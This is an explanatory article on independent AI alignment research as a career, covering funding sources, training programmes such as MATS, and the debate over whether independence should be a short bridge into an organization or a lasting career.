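# Independent alignment research: a step towards a job or a career in itself

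## What independent alignment research is and how it is paid for

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what people want them to, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours calls a system misaligned when it aims to do things that people do not want, and calls the task of finding a technical way to prevent this "the alignment problem". Some researchers experiment on existing models, while others use mathematics or conceptual analysis to study systems that nobody has built yet.

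An independent alignment researcher has no employer or university directing the work, and lives on grants, savings or another job. John Wentworth's guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) equates independence with self-employment. Wentworth set his own agenda and published most of his work on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Each grant application took him about a day, and a decision typically came about a month later.

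A grant to an individual usually covers living costs for some months. Many such grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supported individuals from 2017 until news of its closure in 2026. The Transformative AI Fund and the donor platform Lightcone Commons opened that same year. Other people fund themselves, at least at first. One reader who commented on Wentworth's guide had just given notice at work and had enough money to live on for about three years. Another had a full-time job and children, and treated alignment as a hobby for more than a year before looking for a grant.

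### Three meanings of "independent"

A researcher can be independent in three ways, and can easily be independent in one way but not the others. They may have no employer. They may have no tie to a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Or they may have agenda freedom, the ability to choose and change their research agenda without an employer's approval. A research agenda is the set of problems a researcher has chosen, with the reasons for expecting progress on them to help.

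| | No employer | Own agenda | No tie to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo grantee | Yes | Yes, within what the funder agreed to support | Usually |
| Salaried nonprofit researcher with a free agenda | No | Yes | Usually |
| Fellow hosted by an organization | Yes, though the host supplies money, an office and supervision | In part; the mentor has a say | Depends on the mentor |
| PhD student outside any alignment group | The university directs the thesis, but not alignment work on the side | Yes, for the work on the side | Usually |
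| Lab employee | No | In part; a manager has to agree | No |

Some nonprofit researchers, like the one in the second row, have had both a salary and the freedom to choose their own agenda. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment nonprofits, as by then mainly a handful of people following their individual interests, with no unified agenda.

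Labs also allow some choice. According to Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), both research scientists and research engineers at DeepMind could lead a project if they convinced their manager and collaborators that it was worth pursuing. This gave them real influence over their work, but not agenda freedom, because someone else could refuse.

Fellows are harder to classify as independent or not. MATS is a training programme in which new alignment researchers work under experienced mentors for a few months. Its website, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* (2026), advertises "an independent research fellowship", but lists researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the mentors for the autumn cohort. A fellow may therefore have no employer but spend the whole programme on a problem that a lab employee helped to choose.

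PhD students are the borderline case. A doctoral student wrote *Some advice on independent research* (2022) after doing independent research alongside a PhD for about a year. The student was about to take six months off to do AI safety research full-time. Nobody at the university directed this work, so it counts as independent even though the student had a university place. A thesis on alignment written under a supervisor would not count.

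Some nonprofits let researchers choose their own agendas, so the case for agenda freedom is not by itself a case for working without an employer. Likewise, concern about the influence of frontier labs is no reason to avoid a job at a nonprofit or university that has no connection with them.

### The usual way in

People tend to start with self-study, a training programme or both. Ngo recommends replicating published papers, and thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research in deep learning. He calls the field "mentorship-constrained" and tells beginners to make finding a good mentor their main priority. Programmes such as MATS exist partly to provide mentors.

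More than 527 researchers have trained through MATS since late 2021. The summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or remotely, and MATS gave each fellow a stipend, housing, a computing budget and a research manager to help scope the project and keep it moving. The autumn programme lasts 10 weeks and is part of MATS's move to three cohorts a year. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Over 80% get one, so a fellow may spend more than a year in research before having to find a job or a grant.

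Public writing gives a funder something to judge when the applicant has no relevant degree or publication. The reader with the full-time job left a detailed account of doing this in a comment on Wentworth's guide. They took up alignment around March 2019 without great qualifications, aiming only to write useful comments on other people's posts. They began with an introductory talk, then developed a set of original ideas that turned out to be bad, then a different set, which they blogged about for about a year. Around June 2020 they began looking for full-time funding. The LTFF rejected their application but explained exactly what was missing. The application also circulated among other funders, and one of them offered a grant a few months later.

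An applicant also has to explain why the work would help. Wentworth advises starting by asking what the most important problems in the field are and how you are going to solve them. He thinks the most common mistake among newcomers is to have no picture of the main obstacles to alignment or of how their project would remove one. In the discussion below the guide, a reader who proposed eight weeks of full-time work before applying was told that this was short for doing anything at all, given the time needed to get started, and that 12 to 16 weeks would be better.

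*Some advice on independent research* describes how a grant-funded project typically goes, based on the writer's impressions rather than a count of grants. The researcher makes some early progress, meets obstacles, and cuts the project down. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so the researcher picks out one part of it. By the time that part shows results, the grant is nearly over. The researcher publishes something unfinished, gets a few kind comments, feels dissatisfied and moves on. The essay attributes much of this to the lack of default structure. An independent researcher has to find collaborators, arrange feedback and set deadlines, while an employee would have most of these already.

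### Why people work this way

According to the same essay, existing institutions often want to hire people who can construct a good research agenda and carry it out, while people who can't do so yet will probably produce weak research alone. Taken at face value, this leaves few people for whom independence makes sense.

The essay then gives several situations where it does. A master's or PhD student may want to do some alignment research alongside a degree in something else. A researcher may have an agenda that no existing group treats as a priority, and Wentworth is the main example. Some people do not want a full-time job, and others are good enough for one but cannot find a vacancy. Some people prefer to stay independent, for the freedom or to live in a particular place.

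Some people work independently because of where they live. The commenter whom the LTFF rejected could not join an organization because that would have meant moving to a different city. A reader of *Some advice on independent research* gave the same reason, and added that few organizations would hire remote staff at the time. Neither cited the freedom to choose their own research agenda as a reason for working independently.

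Whether independent work is practical also depends on the type of research. In 2022 Rogers-Smith listed industry, nonprofits, universities and independent work as possible settings for people who lead theoretical projects, but only the first three for people who lead experimental projects. Experiments need computing power and often access to models, which an organization can provide more easily. Ngo judged, however, that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, was much easier to do outside industry labs than research on using powerful models to supervise other models.

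### The usual ways out

An independent researcher whose grant is ending can take a job, start a PhD, found an organization, ask for a renewal (a further grant from the same funder) or leave the field. Some people do several of these in turn. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, did independent alignment research and a PhD in machine learning, took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23, and now runs Apollo Research, a technical alignment organization in London. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS to a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. MATS presents both as success stories on its website, so their careers don't show how common each route is.

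The figures on how common independent research is come from a few surveys by MATS of its own former fellows. In early to mid 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control (methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it is misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS also followed up with the fellows from its spring 2024 extension about five months later, when 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 33% were pursuing independent research. These two groups may overlap, since independent research can be full-time.

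So independence was a common next step after the programme, at least among people who answered. The figures do not show how long it lasted. They also leave out anyone who went straight from self-study to a grant, and people who left the field may have been less inclined to reply. MATS now says that 80% of alumni work in alignment, transparency or security. The corresponding 78% in the 2024 survey combined employed and independent alumni, so the newer figure alone is weak evidence of how many have an employer.

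### The alternatives in 2026

Former MATS fellows have found work in every main part of the field, and the list of their employers on the MATS website is a fair guide to the kinds of employer that exist. The labs include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and the nonprofits include Redwood Research, METR, FAR.AI and MIRI. The list also has safety companies such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability, and university groups at Berkeley, MIT and Mila in Montreal. The government employer is the UK AI Security Institute, where a former fellow, Joseph Bloom, heads the team on model transparency.

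These employers ask for different things. 80,000 Hours estimates that a PhD takes four to six years, and its main benefit is practice in setting and carrying out an agenda. Universities pay less than industry. Labs have posts for research and for putting safety methods into products. The product posts require senior software engineering skills, which people typically gain over years in industry. Labs fill many of these posts from their own staff, so it is hard to move into one from a fellowship or a grant.

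Getting hired is generally difficult. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that organizations lacked senior people to supervise junior ones, so employers looked for candidates who needed little supervision. To judge candidates, employers relied most on having worked with them or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Some interviewees thought a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close guidance. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions and trains the kind of people the report discusses, but the interviewees were describing their own hiring.

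### How many people do this

Nobody has a precise count of technical AI safety researchers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives a figure of about 300 working full-time, reached mostly by adding up the staff of known organizations. A September 2025 count using the same method found about 620 full-time equivalents at 68 organizations. Both counts rely on rough guesses for many groups, and the later one is probably too low because it leaves out researchers whose employers do not present themselves as AI safety organizations.

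There is no sound estimate of the share of alignment researchers who work independently. The 2022 count came closest, with about 80 people in a category called "Other". After a critic pointed out that an earlier version had counted many employed researchers twice, the estimator filled this category by looking up everyone who had written on the Alignment Forum in roughly the previous six months. But the 80 include academics and participants in programmes such as MATS. Even if all of them had been independent, they would have been only about a quarter of the field, and the count would still miss anyone who worked alone and did not post on that forum. The 2025 count doesn't help because it counts people by organization and, apart from a few one-person entries, leaves out those without one.

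### The dispute

Funders and researchers broadly accept that some people should work independently for a time, but they disagree about what should come next. Some think the right support is a bridge grant, which funds independent work for a limited time so that the person can then get a job or start an organization. Others think independent research can be a career in itself, and that funders should be willing to renew a good researcher's grant for years.

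*Some advice on independent research* treats independence as either a step towards a job or a career in itself, and recommends a different goal for each. Someone who expects to be independent for half a year should aim to show an employer that they understand the frontier of their subject and can contribute to it. Someone who means to continue for several years needs to show a funder that they have a solid plan and can carry it out. The essay expects most people to be in the first group but gives no figures.

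The two views differ on three questions: whether a person can in practice live on grants for years, whether people do better research alone or inside an organization, and what happens to the range of problems the field studies when independent researchers join frontier labs.

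## The case for independence as a short bridge into an organization

Adam Gleave set out the bridge view in December 2020, when he was one of five volunteer managers of the Long-Term Future Fund. In an online question session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), a reader asked how the fund planned to help independent researchers stay independent. The reader had seen few grants renewed and worried that people whose funding ran out would retreat to academia or an established organization. Gleave thought an organization was usually the better place to do research.

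### Gleave's argument

Most employers avoid risk when hiring, and Gleave thought they were right to. Dismissing someone tends to harm morale, and internships and trial periods take a lot of supervisors' time. Employers therefore often turn down candidates who might be excellent but might also be bad hires. A funder can take that chance more easily because a grant ends by itself. After working independently for a while, the grantee has a more substantial portfolio, which makes the next employer less uncertain about hiring them.

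He wanted people to move on afterwards because he saw "huge advantages" in the structure and mentorship organizations can provide, and thought it was hard to do great work independently. He was still open to funding long-term independent work, but first wanted a compelling case that no organization would be a good fit for the applicant. He was happy to offer "bridge" funding to people slightly below the hiring bar. He was hesitant about a future in which a large fraction of researchers worked independently for the long term, and if organizations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster.

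Gleave's bridge could be fairly long, since he had in mind people who would probably meet the hiring bar "in the next few years". Many grants lasted a year or less, but the fund was willing to renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and independence was still their best option. It held renewals to a higher standard than first grants, because it deliberately backed projects that might well fail and did not want to fund a failed project twice.

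Flourishing communities of independent researchers could have made him keener on long-term independence. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum supplied some of the infrastructure, but he thought working independently was still much worse than working for an organization, especially for anyone who might later want a traditional career. Some of what he hoped for now exists. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) mentions shared offices such as Constellation, LISA and FAR Labs, where researchers can meet grantmakers, but says that many people who would benefit lack access to them. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* (2026), written by an independent researcher, describes about a dozen of the researcher's friends who had taken introductory AI safety courses. Very few went on to publish peer-reviewed technical work, and those who gave up on research blamed a lack of mentorship and guidance.

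Gleave was giving his own judgement, and he gave no figures on what the fund's grantees went on to do. He also recommended grants of this kind himself. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, he wrote up a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research, to help Shimi move into the field from theoretical computer science. Some later testimony suggests that the bridge can lead to a job. A manager writing in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024) believed that Anthropic had hired some of the fund's independent grantees.

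### Too few jobs, and founders without mentors

Linda Linsefors replied to Gleave twice in the Long-Term Future Fund thread. She first argued that organizations did not have enough openings for everyone who wanted to help. Entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was not a strong sign that the person would have done badly. Asya Bergal, another fund manager, agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about independent work. Gleave largely agreed too. He often saw extremely talented people fail to get into AI PhD programs when he was sure they would have had an offer a few years earlier.

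A shortage of jobs is a good reason to fund people whom employers have rejected, but it also makes independent work less likely to lead to a job. If good candidates are being rejected only because there are too few jobs, a stronger portfolio will help one of them at the expense of another.

In her second reply, on mentorship, Linsefors argued that the people who started the existing AI safety organizations had no AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. She described an organization as little more than a crystallized collaboration between people who used to be independent. She also doubted that existing organizations would keep up with the field's growth, and was working with others on a looser structure based on personal connections rather than formal employment.

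The founders' example shows that good work without a mentor is possible. It is weaker evidence of how often it happens, because people who tried and failed left no organization behind. Early founders also had no established organization to join, so they faced a different choice from a newcomer today. But Linsefors had pointed out that an independent researcher can reach an organization by starting one, a route that Gleave's argument left out.

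### What a grant can buy: an invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how Gleave's argument about hiring works. Suppose 100 people want research jobs, and 20 of them are strong researchers. Employers can't tell which 20, and will hire only candidates with at least a 50% chance of being strong. At the start each person has a 20% chance, so nobody gets a job.

A funder now gives each of the 100 people $50,000 to work independently. By the end, 80% of the strong researchers and 20% of the others have produced a good portfolio.

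| | Good portfolio | Weak portfolio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong researchers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Others | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Of the 32 people with a good portfolio, 16 are strong. A good portfolio therefore raises the chance that a candidate is strong from 20% to 50%, which makes employers willing to hire. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. The odds that a candidate is strong start at 1 to 4. Strong researchers are four times as likely as others to produce a good portfolio (80% against 20%), so seeing one multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1.

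The grants cost $5 million in total, or about $156,000 for each employable candidate and $312,000 for each strong one. The hypothetical grant is about the size of some real ones. The ARM Fund, which the LTFF's grantmaking team launched in December 2023, lists a past LTFF grant of $52,000 to Arthur Conmy for six months of research.

An employer could also find strong researchers by hiring people and seeing how they do. Apollo Research's 2023 funding appeal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, put the annual cost of one technical employee at $150,000 to $250,000, including computing and overheads. Suppose the cost is $200,000 and a year on the job reveals who is strong. An employer who picked at random from the original 100 would have to hire five people, at a cost of $1 million, to find one strong researcher, and would then have to dismiss the other four. With the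 grants, the employer would hire two and dismiss one, and the two salaries and the grants together would cost about $712,000. The grants therefore save about $288,000 and spare the employer three dismissals, which were Gleave's concern. The employer saves even more, because the funder pays for the grants.

All this depends on how well a portfolio separates strong researchers from the rest. If 30% of the others produced a good portfolio instead of 20%, only 16 of the 40 good portfolios would belong to strong researchers. A candidate with a good portfolio would then have a 40% chance of being strong, which is below the employers' bar, so nobody would get a job and the $5 million would have achieved nothing for hiring. When one candidate in five is strong, the strong ones have to be at least four times as likely as the others to produce a good portfolio for the bar to be met. Linsefors worried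 that fierce competition would lead people to Goodhart on career incentives, aiming at whatever employers reward and losing sight of good research. If that happened, more of the others would learn to produce a portfolio that looks good.

A grant can also harm a strong researcher's prospects. In the example, four strong people end up with a weak portfolio. Employers now put each one's chance of being strong at about 6% (4 in 68), down from 20% before the grant.

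Employers may not learn much from a portfolio alone, since those MATS interviewed relied mainly on first-hand experience of a candidate or a colleague's word. A year of successful independent work is still decent evidence that someone needs little supervision. A grantee who worked with an established researcher could offer both this evidence and that researcher's word. Conmy's grant, for example, paid for him to work with Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability.

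Peer review can also make a portfolio more convincing, and it is open to people who don't know anyone in the field. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* is a first-hand account of two people spending eight months on a paper that a 2026 workshop accepted. They took two weeks to check that the idea was possible, four months to build it and collect results, and four more to write it up. The essay argues that the credibility of a reviewed paper and the contacts a researcher can make at a conference can turn AI safety research into a viable career. It doesn't report a job offer, so it is better evidence of the work a portfolio takes than of how employers judge one. The project also took longer than Conmy's grant lasted, for a paper the essay calls nothing radical.

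### If the number of jobs is fixed

So far the example has assumed that employers will hire anyone who meets their bar. Suppose instead that they have only ten posts, and already have plenty of candidates with an even chance of being strong researchers. On average, five of their ten hires will be strong. If the grants add 32 more candidates with the same even chance, employers will still get five strong researchers on average, and the funder's $5 million will have affected only who gets hired.

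Grants can still help with a fixed number of jobs, if they let employers find better people than they would otherwise have hired. If seven of the ten were strong instead of five, the field would gain two strong researchers, at $2.5 million each. That is eight times the cost in the original example. (Both figures leave out the value of the research that people do during their grants, which matters more to those who see independence as a career.)

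The number of jobs is growing, but more slowly than the number of people who want them. Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, reported in 2025 that applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50% a year and applications from would-be fellows even faster, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. The rough counts of the field from 2022 and 2025 suggest a similar growth rate for researchers. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher rises by at least 20% a year and doubles in about four years. This doesn't measure the shortage of jobs directly, because many applicants may not be employable.

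Employers can have both vacancies and a queue of applicants because they mostly lack senior people. A bridge grant is therefore most useful when it helps someone learn to work without close supervision or to supervise others. If it only makes a promising junior candidate slightly more convincing, the calculation with ten posts is probably more accurate.

### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

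Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that the field needed more employers. He had just started Apollo Research, and warned readers that this made him biased. He wrote that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organization, find mentors there and help it grow, but he thought existing organizations were growing too slowly to take on all the people who could contribute.

His main evidence was the quality of the people being turned away. Apollo was new, yet he thought its current applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations. He estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many people who could contribute as there were places for them. The low figure counted only people who could do useful work within a month of being hired, and the high figure included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He based the estimate on conversations with people doing the hiring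 and on seeing other organizations and training programmes reject people he thought somebody should hire. He had no solid method and said he would love someone to do the estimate properly.

Hobbhahn regarded independent research as "a temporary solution for a small subset of people". Grants were hard to get in 2023, people with families or established careers seldom wanted to take the risk, and many others preferred working in a team, which he also thought was more productive. Experienced engineers at technology companies might leave for a job at a safety organization, but he did not expect them to leave for a grant, so even plentiful grants would fail to attract many of the people he wanted.

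He also thought the field had to grow very quickly. He guessed that it had between 100 and 500 full-time workers, compared with about 130,000 for the Manhattan Project and 400,000 for the Apollo space programme. He thought a handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but that tenfold growth in two years would probably require new ones. Those targets mean multiplying the field by about 1.8 or 3.2 each year. Kidd's figure of 1.25 is well below even the slower rate, so on Hobbhahn's assumptions the field is still growing too slowly. That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with Manhattan and Apollo, which only works if alignment resembles a huge engineering project that thousands of people can divide among themselves. Hobbhahn called this part of his argument fairly speculative.

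The more modest, practical proposal was for funders to offer a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year to a group of up to five, including salaries, computing and an office. Two to five people could also start with half a year of independent funding to see whether they worked well together, and disband with no hard feelings if they didn't. They wouldn't need an original research agenda at first, because they could spend a year or so replicating and extending other people's work. This is still a bridge grant, but unlike Gleave's version, it funds a group that becomes the employer if things go well.

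Hobbhahn wanted at least half of all MATS fellows to have a job straight after the programme, and thought the field was far from this in 2023. About half of the alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey had jobs or internships in the field, but some had finished the programme long before, so it's unclear from the survey whether the field met his benchmark.

### From a stipend to Apollo Research

People often cite Hobbhahn's own career as an example of the bridge working. He began a PhD in Bayesian machine learning in Tübingen in 2020, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. In July 2022 the LTFF awarded him $30,103 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside the PhD. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, written by the same grantmaking team, says he already had a good record of AI safety posts on the Alignment Forum and a place in a highly selective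 German scholarship programme. It lists several papers with leading researchers, and the founding of Apollo, as outcomes of the grant.

During the same period he joined the winter 2022–23 cohort of MATS, where Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored him. The programme had 58 fellows that winter and ran for six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. On 30 May 2023, eleven months after the stipend was awarded, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Beren Millidge and colleagues, 2023) introduced an organization that would test AI systems for deception, meaning that a model appears aligned but is not.

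It is hard to say how much of this was due to the stipend. Hobbhahn says in MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. Founders need to trust one another, and at MATS they could get to know each other and watch each other's research progress without committing to anything. A grant to work alone would not have provided this. Hobbhahn also had a university place and published work before the LTFF paid him anything, so he might have reached the same point without the grant. Both MATS and the fund had reason to present him as a success.

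Starting the organization took far more money than the stipend. The founders had enough to begin with, but *Announcing Apollo Research* reported a shortfall of $1.4 million for the first year and said they could make good use of $7 million to $10 million on top of existing funding. They started with an unusually large team and expected this to work because many had worked together before and all agreed on a fairly concrete agenda. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, took legal and financial responsibility for Apollo as its fiscal sponsor while it got going. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recommended one grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo for general support, about 72 times the size of Hobbhahn's stipend.

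The founders planned to leave their sponsor after 6 to 12 months, but it took more than two and a half years. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose, and setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with monitoring for AI agents. In 2023 the founders had been wary of the incentives that come with selling products and would have preferred to rely on philanthropic or public money alone. Founding an organization gave Hobbhahn a lasting place to do research, but he still had to find money.

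Apollo has since become an employer for other people. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) mentions plans for more hiring in research, policy and national security in the second half of the year. Seven people signed Apollo's original announcement. If one person in the invented example founded an organization of that size, the number of posts would rise from ten to seventeen. The number of jobs is therefore not fixed when people can found organizations, provided that the new organization attracts new money rather than drawing funding away from existing employers.

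Hobbhahn still supports small independent projects and exploratory research as a regrantor on Manifund, a funding platform where donors let chosen individuals decide how to spend their money. Hobbhahn aims to make grants of between $1,000 and $10,000. A grant of that size can help someone test an idea, but very few people could live on one for long.

### Who can found an organization

Few independent researchers will found an organization. MATS names two founders from Hobbhahn's cohort of 58: Jesse Hoogland, who started the research organization Timaeus, and Hobbhahn himself. There may have been others, but if two is about right, roughly one fellow in thirty became a founder, and these fellows had already been through a selective programme.

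Kidd thinks founders are scarce partly because of temperament. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, and he thinks such people are seldom as willing to take risks as a founder needs to be. Researchers in the field also have higher status and better pay than founders. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organizations explicitly, and career advisers to treat founding as a career path in its own right. Kidd runs an organization that he helped to build, and describes his essay as mostly "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it also said that the field lacks organizations. Both positions fit the bridge view, but neither depends on a particular limit on how long a person should stay independent.

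A founder also has to manage people, which takes time away from research. One reader of Hobbhahn's 2023 essay suggested that most people capable of founding an organization could be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn agreed that this was true of many people, but not of those whose agenda no existing organization shared. He also thought a founder could often build a team faster than a new manager could. The reader replied that large companies typically grow at about the same percentage rate as small ones, and so add more jobs in total. Another reader had once favored expanding existing organizations, but after talking to people who worked at some of them, concluded that it was much harder than it looks. Kidd, however, lists several successful founders who still work in research-heavy roles, including Hobbhahn and Gleave himself.

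Funders have found new organizations harder to judge than individuals. In the 2020 question session Oliver Habryka, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, said that the fund could not evaluate an organization well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, and that supporting three organizations at $500,000 each would take almost its whole budget. Gleave was more optimistic and suggested a separate team or fund for larger grants. Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in reply to Hobbhahn in 2023 that seed funding often led to complications that academic and career-transition grants did not, especially with young, inexperienced founders. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to change careers. A researcher could easily get a bridge grant and then find that nobody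 would fund the organization they planned to start.

People also disagree about whether more founders would be good for the field. A critic who replied to *AI safety undervalues founders* expected that young people encouraged to start something in AI safety would mostly build training environments to sell to AI labs. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The critic thought this proved little, since the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years.

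They also disagreed about selection. Kidd thought programmes could handle many weaker applicants by keeping their standards high, and pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic replied that the more people want to get in, the harder they work at looking suitable, so a falling acceptance rate is no evidence that the successful applicants are better. Portfolios have the same weakness in the hiring example, where they stop being useful once enough weaker candidates can produce good ones.

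The critic did want more organizations, but only ones founded by people with a good strategic understanding of the problem. To develop and demonstrate that understanding, a future founder would have to publish their thinking or spend a long time working under a mentor who had. An independent researcher on a grant is free to do this kind of writing, and may need more time for it than someone who only wants a portfolio good enough to get a job.

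## The case for independence as a lasting career

Adam Gleave saw independent research as something to do until an organization would hire you, but John Wentworth saw it as a career. In his 2021 guide, Wentworth called it "an awesome job". He was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. The guide was for people who like the idea of charting their own course, and he thought alignment suited them especially well.

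### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts from the claim that alignment is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers don't yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of progress. They lack answers, and he thinks they also lack the right frames for asking the questions. A frame here is a view of what the key problems are, how to describe them and which tools to use.

If the existing frames are inadequate, work that adds to one of them may lead nowhere. Wentworth therefore thinks the field needs people who will come up with new frames. They can't be committed to the strategies of today's senior researchers and organizations, because those strategies rest on the old frames. A self-employed researcher has no such commitment.

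The last step assumes that employers hire people to work within frames the employers already accept. Wentworth doesn't argue for this at length, but it is plausible, since managers have to judge the work and colleagues have to be able to use it. Steven Byrnes, who has also set his own agenda for years, gives another reason to expect this of companies. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he doubts that profit-seeking firms will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. The assumption isn't true of every employer, as the freedom of MIRI's researchers shows.

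Starting a new approach can be worth more than contributing to an established one, but this may depend on whether others join in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many people work on an established approach with a 20% chance of being the right one. One more person raises the chance of finishing it in time by 0.1 percentage points, and so raises the overall chance of success by 0.02 points (20% of 0.1). A new approach has only a 2% chance of being right, but nobody is working on it, so one person raises the chance of finishing it by 3 points. That adds 0.06 points (2% of 3), three times as much. But if one person can make that difference only when others join in, and there is only a one in five chance that they will, the new approach adds 0.012 points, less than joining the established one would.

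Wentworth knew it would be hard to get others to join in. He quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and devoted as much attention to rival schools as to nature. An alignment researcher with a new frame likewise has to spend a lot of time explaining it and the intuitions behind it to people who think in other terms. Wentworth considers this necessary for spreading ideas and for getting paid.

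One reader drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if alignment is pre-paradigmatic, researchers should try to make it paradigmatic by solving concrete technical problems and publishing where others can judge the results. Otherwise the field might spend too long discussing research agendas. The reader also had anecdotal evidence that well-known researchers from other fields stayed away because progress in alignment was hard to measure.

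Wentworth also wants a paradigm and considers finding the right one a central part of the job. The two disagree about whether it will come from new frames or from practice on concrete problems. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up on the field becoming paradigmatic soon, and that he and his collaborator would have to do more of the work themselves.

### Getting paid for an unusual idea

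Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things over the next year, and received his first grant in late 2019. He had never been to graduate school. He guessed that someone with a similar background who knew from the start that they wanted to do alignment research could get funding within a few months. A grant application took him a day, partly because he had already published the ideas behind it.

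Wentworth thought that most people who could clearly explain the field's main problems, and how they would solve them, did get funding, even if their explanation didn't convince the funder. He once discussed grant applications with Evan Hubinger, who evaluated them and had very different views on alignment. They concluded that they would probably rank applications differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any money. At the time there was enough money to fund an idea that an evaluator thought was probably wrong, as long as it could plausibly be valuable.

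Grants have an advantage over jobs here because a funder can support ten researchers whose views contradict each other, while an employer usually needs its staff to work together. But this advantage depends on having plenty of money. Suppose six of ten applicants have a plausible case. Wentworth and Hubinger would fund the same people if they had enough money for all six. With enough for only two, each would choose his favorites, and an applicant with an unusual frame would need an evaluator who shared it.

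Having an unusual frame is also harder than it sounds. Wentworth quotes Adam Shimi's remark that people who set out in a new direction usually end up in the most obvious one, which everyone else has already tried. Wentworth recommends using knowledge that others in the field lack. His own work on agency draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He therefore wanted the field to recruit older people with broad technical knowledge, such as postgraduates and adjunct professors, and told them they could probably earn more as independent alignment researchers.

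### Wanting the work or wanting the life

Another reader had at times longed for the imagined life of an independent alignment researcher, and worried that people who feel this way might give up a good career or take a financial risk they couldn't afford. The reader thought Wentworth's enthusiasm needed a warning, especially because the stakes of alignment make people emotional.

Byrnes is the commenter who treated alignment as a hobby before looking for a grant. His career suggests one way for people to find out whether they want to do the research before they quit a job. Alignment was his fourth long and intense internet hobby, and he described such hobbies as exhausting. Alignment as a hobby involves reading, writing and being wrong in public, without the free time or freedom from a boss that might attract someone to independence, so anyone who still wants to do it after a year probably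 wants the work itself.

Byrnes also began with much more modest aims than Wentworth recommends, and told readers who couldn't imagine aiming for a major contribution not to let Wentworth scare them off. Wentworth agreed that there were other ways into the field and added Byrnes's story to the guide as a good example. The hobby route is slow, though, and requires a job that leaves some energy for research.

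A 50-year-old independent researcher agreed that parts of alignment suit people working alone, but also warned that a good new idea might attract little interest or feedback. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum seemed open to every new idea, the researcher wrote, but one could equally see them as a place where people discuss the problems and styles of research they already prefer.

### Wentworth from 2021 to 2025

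In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. The fund reported that four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one did not score it. The managers credited him with a large body of good work that had influenced leading safety researchers. He had received a few grants from the fund by the end of that year.

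The hypothesis is that some concepts fit the physical world so well that very different minds will arrive at them. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion until almost all information about the starting state is useless for prediction. Only a few quantities still help, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligent AI would all have to use them. If the concepts people care about are also natural, researchers might find them inside an AI system and direct its goals at them.

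Wentworth's main result so far concerns what he calls natural latents. A latent is a quantity that a model uses but nobody observes directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about the world using different internal concepts, and ask when one agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of the other's.

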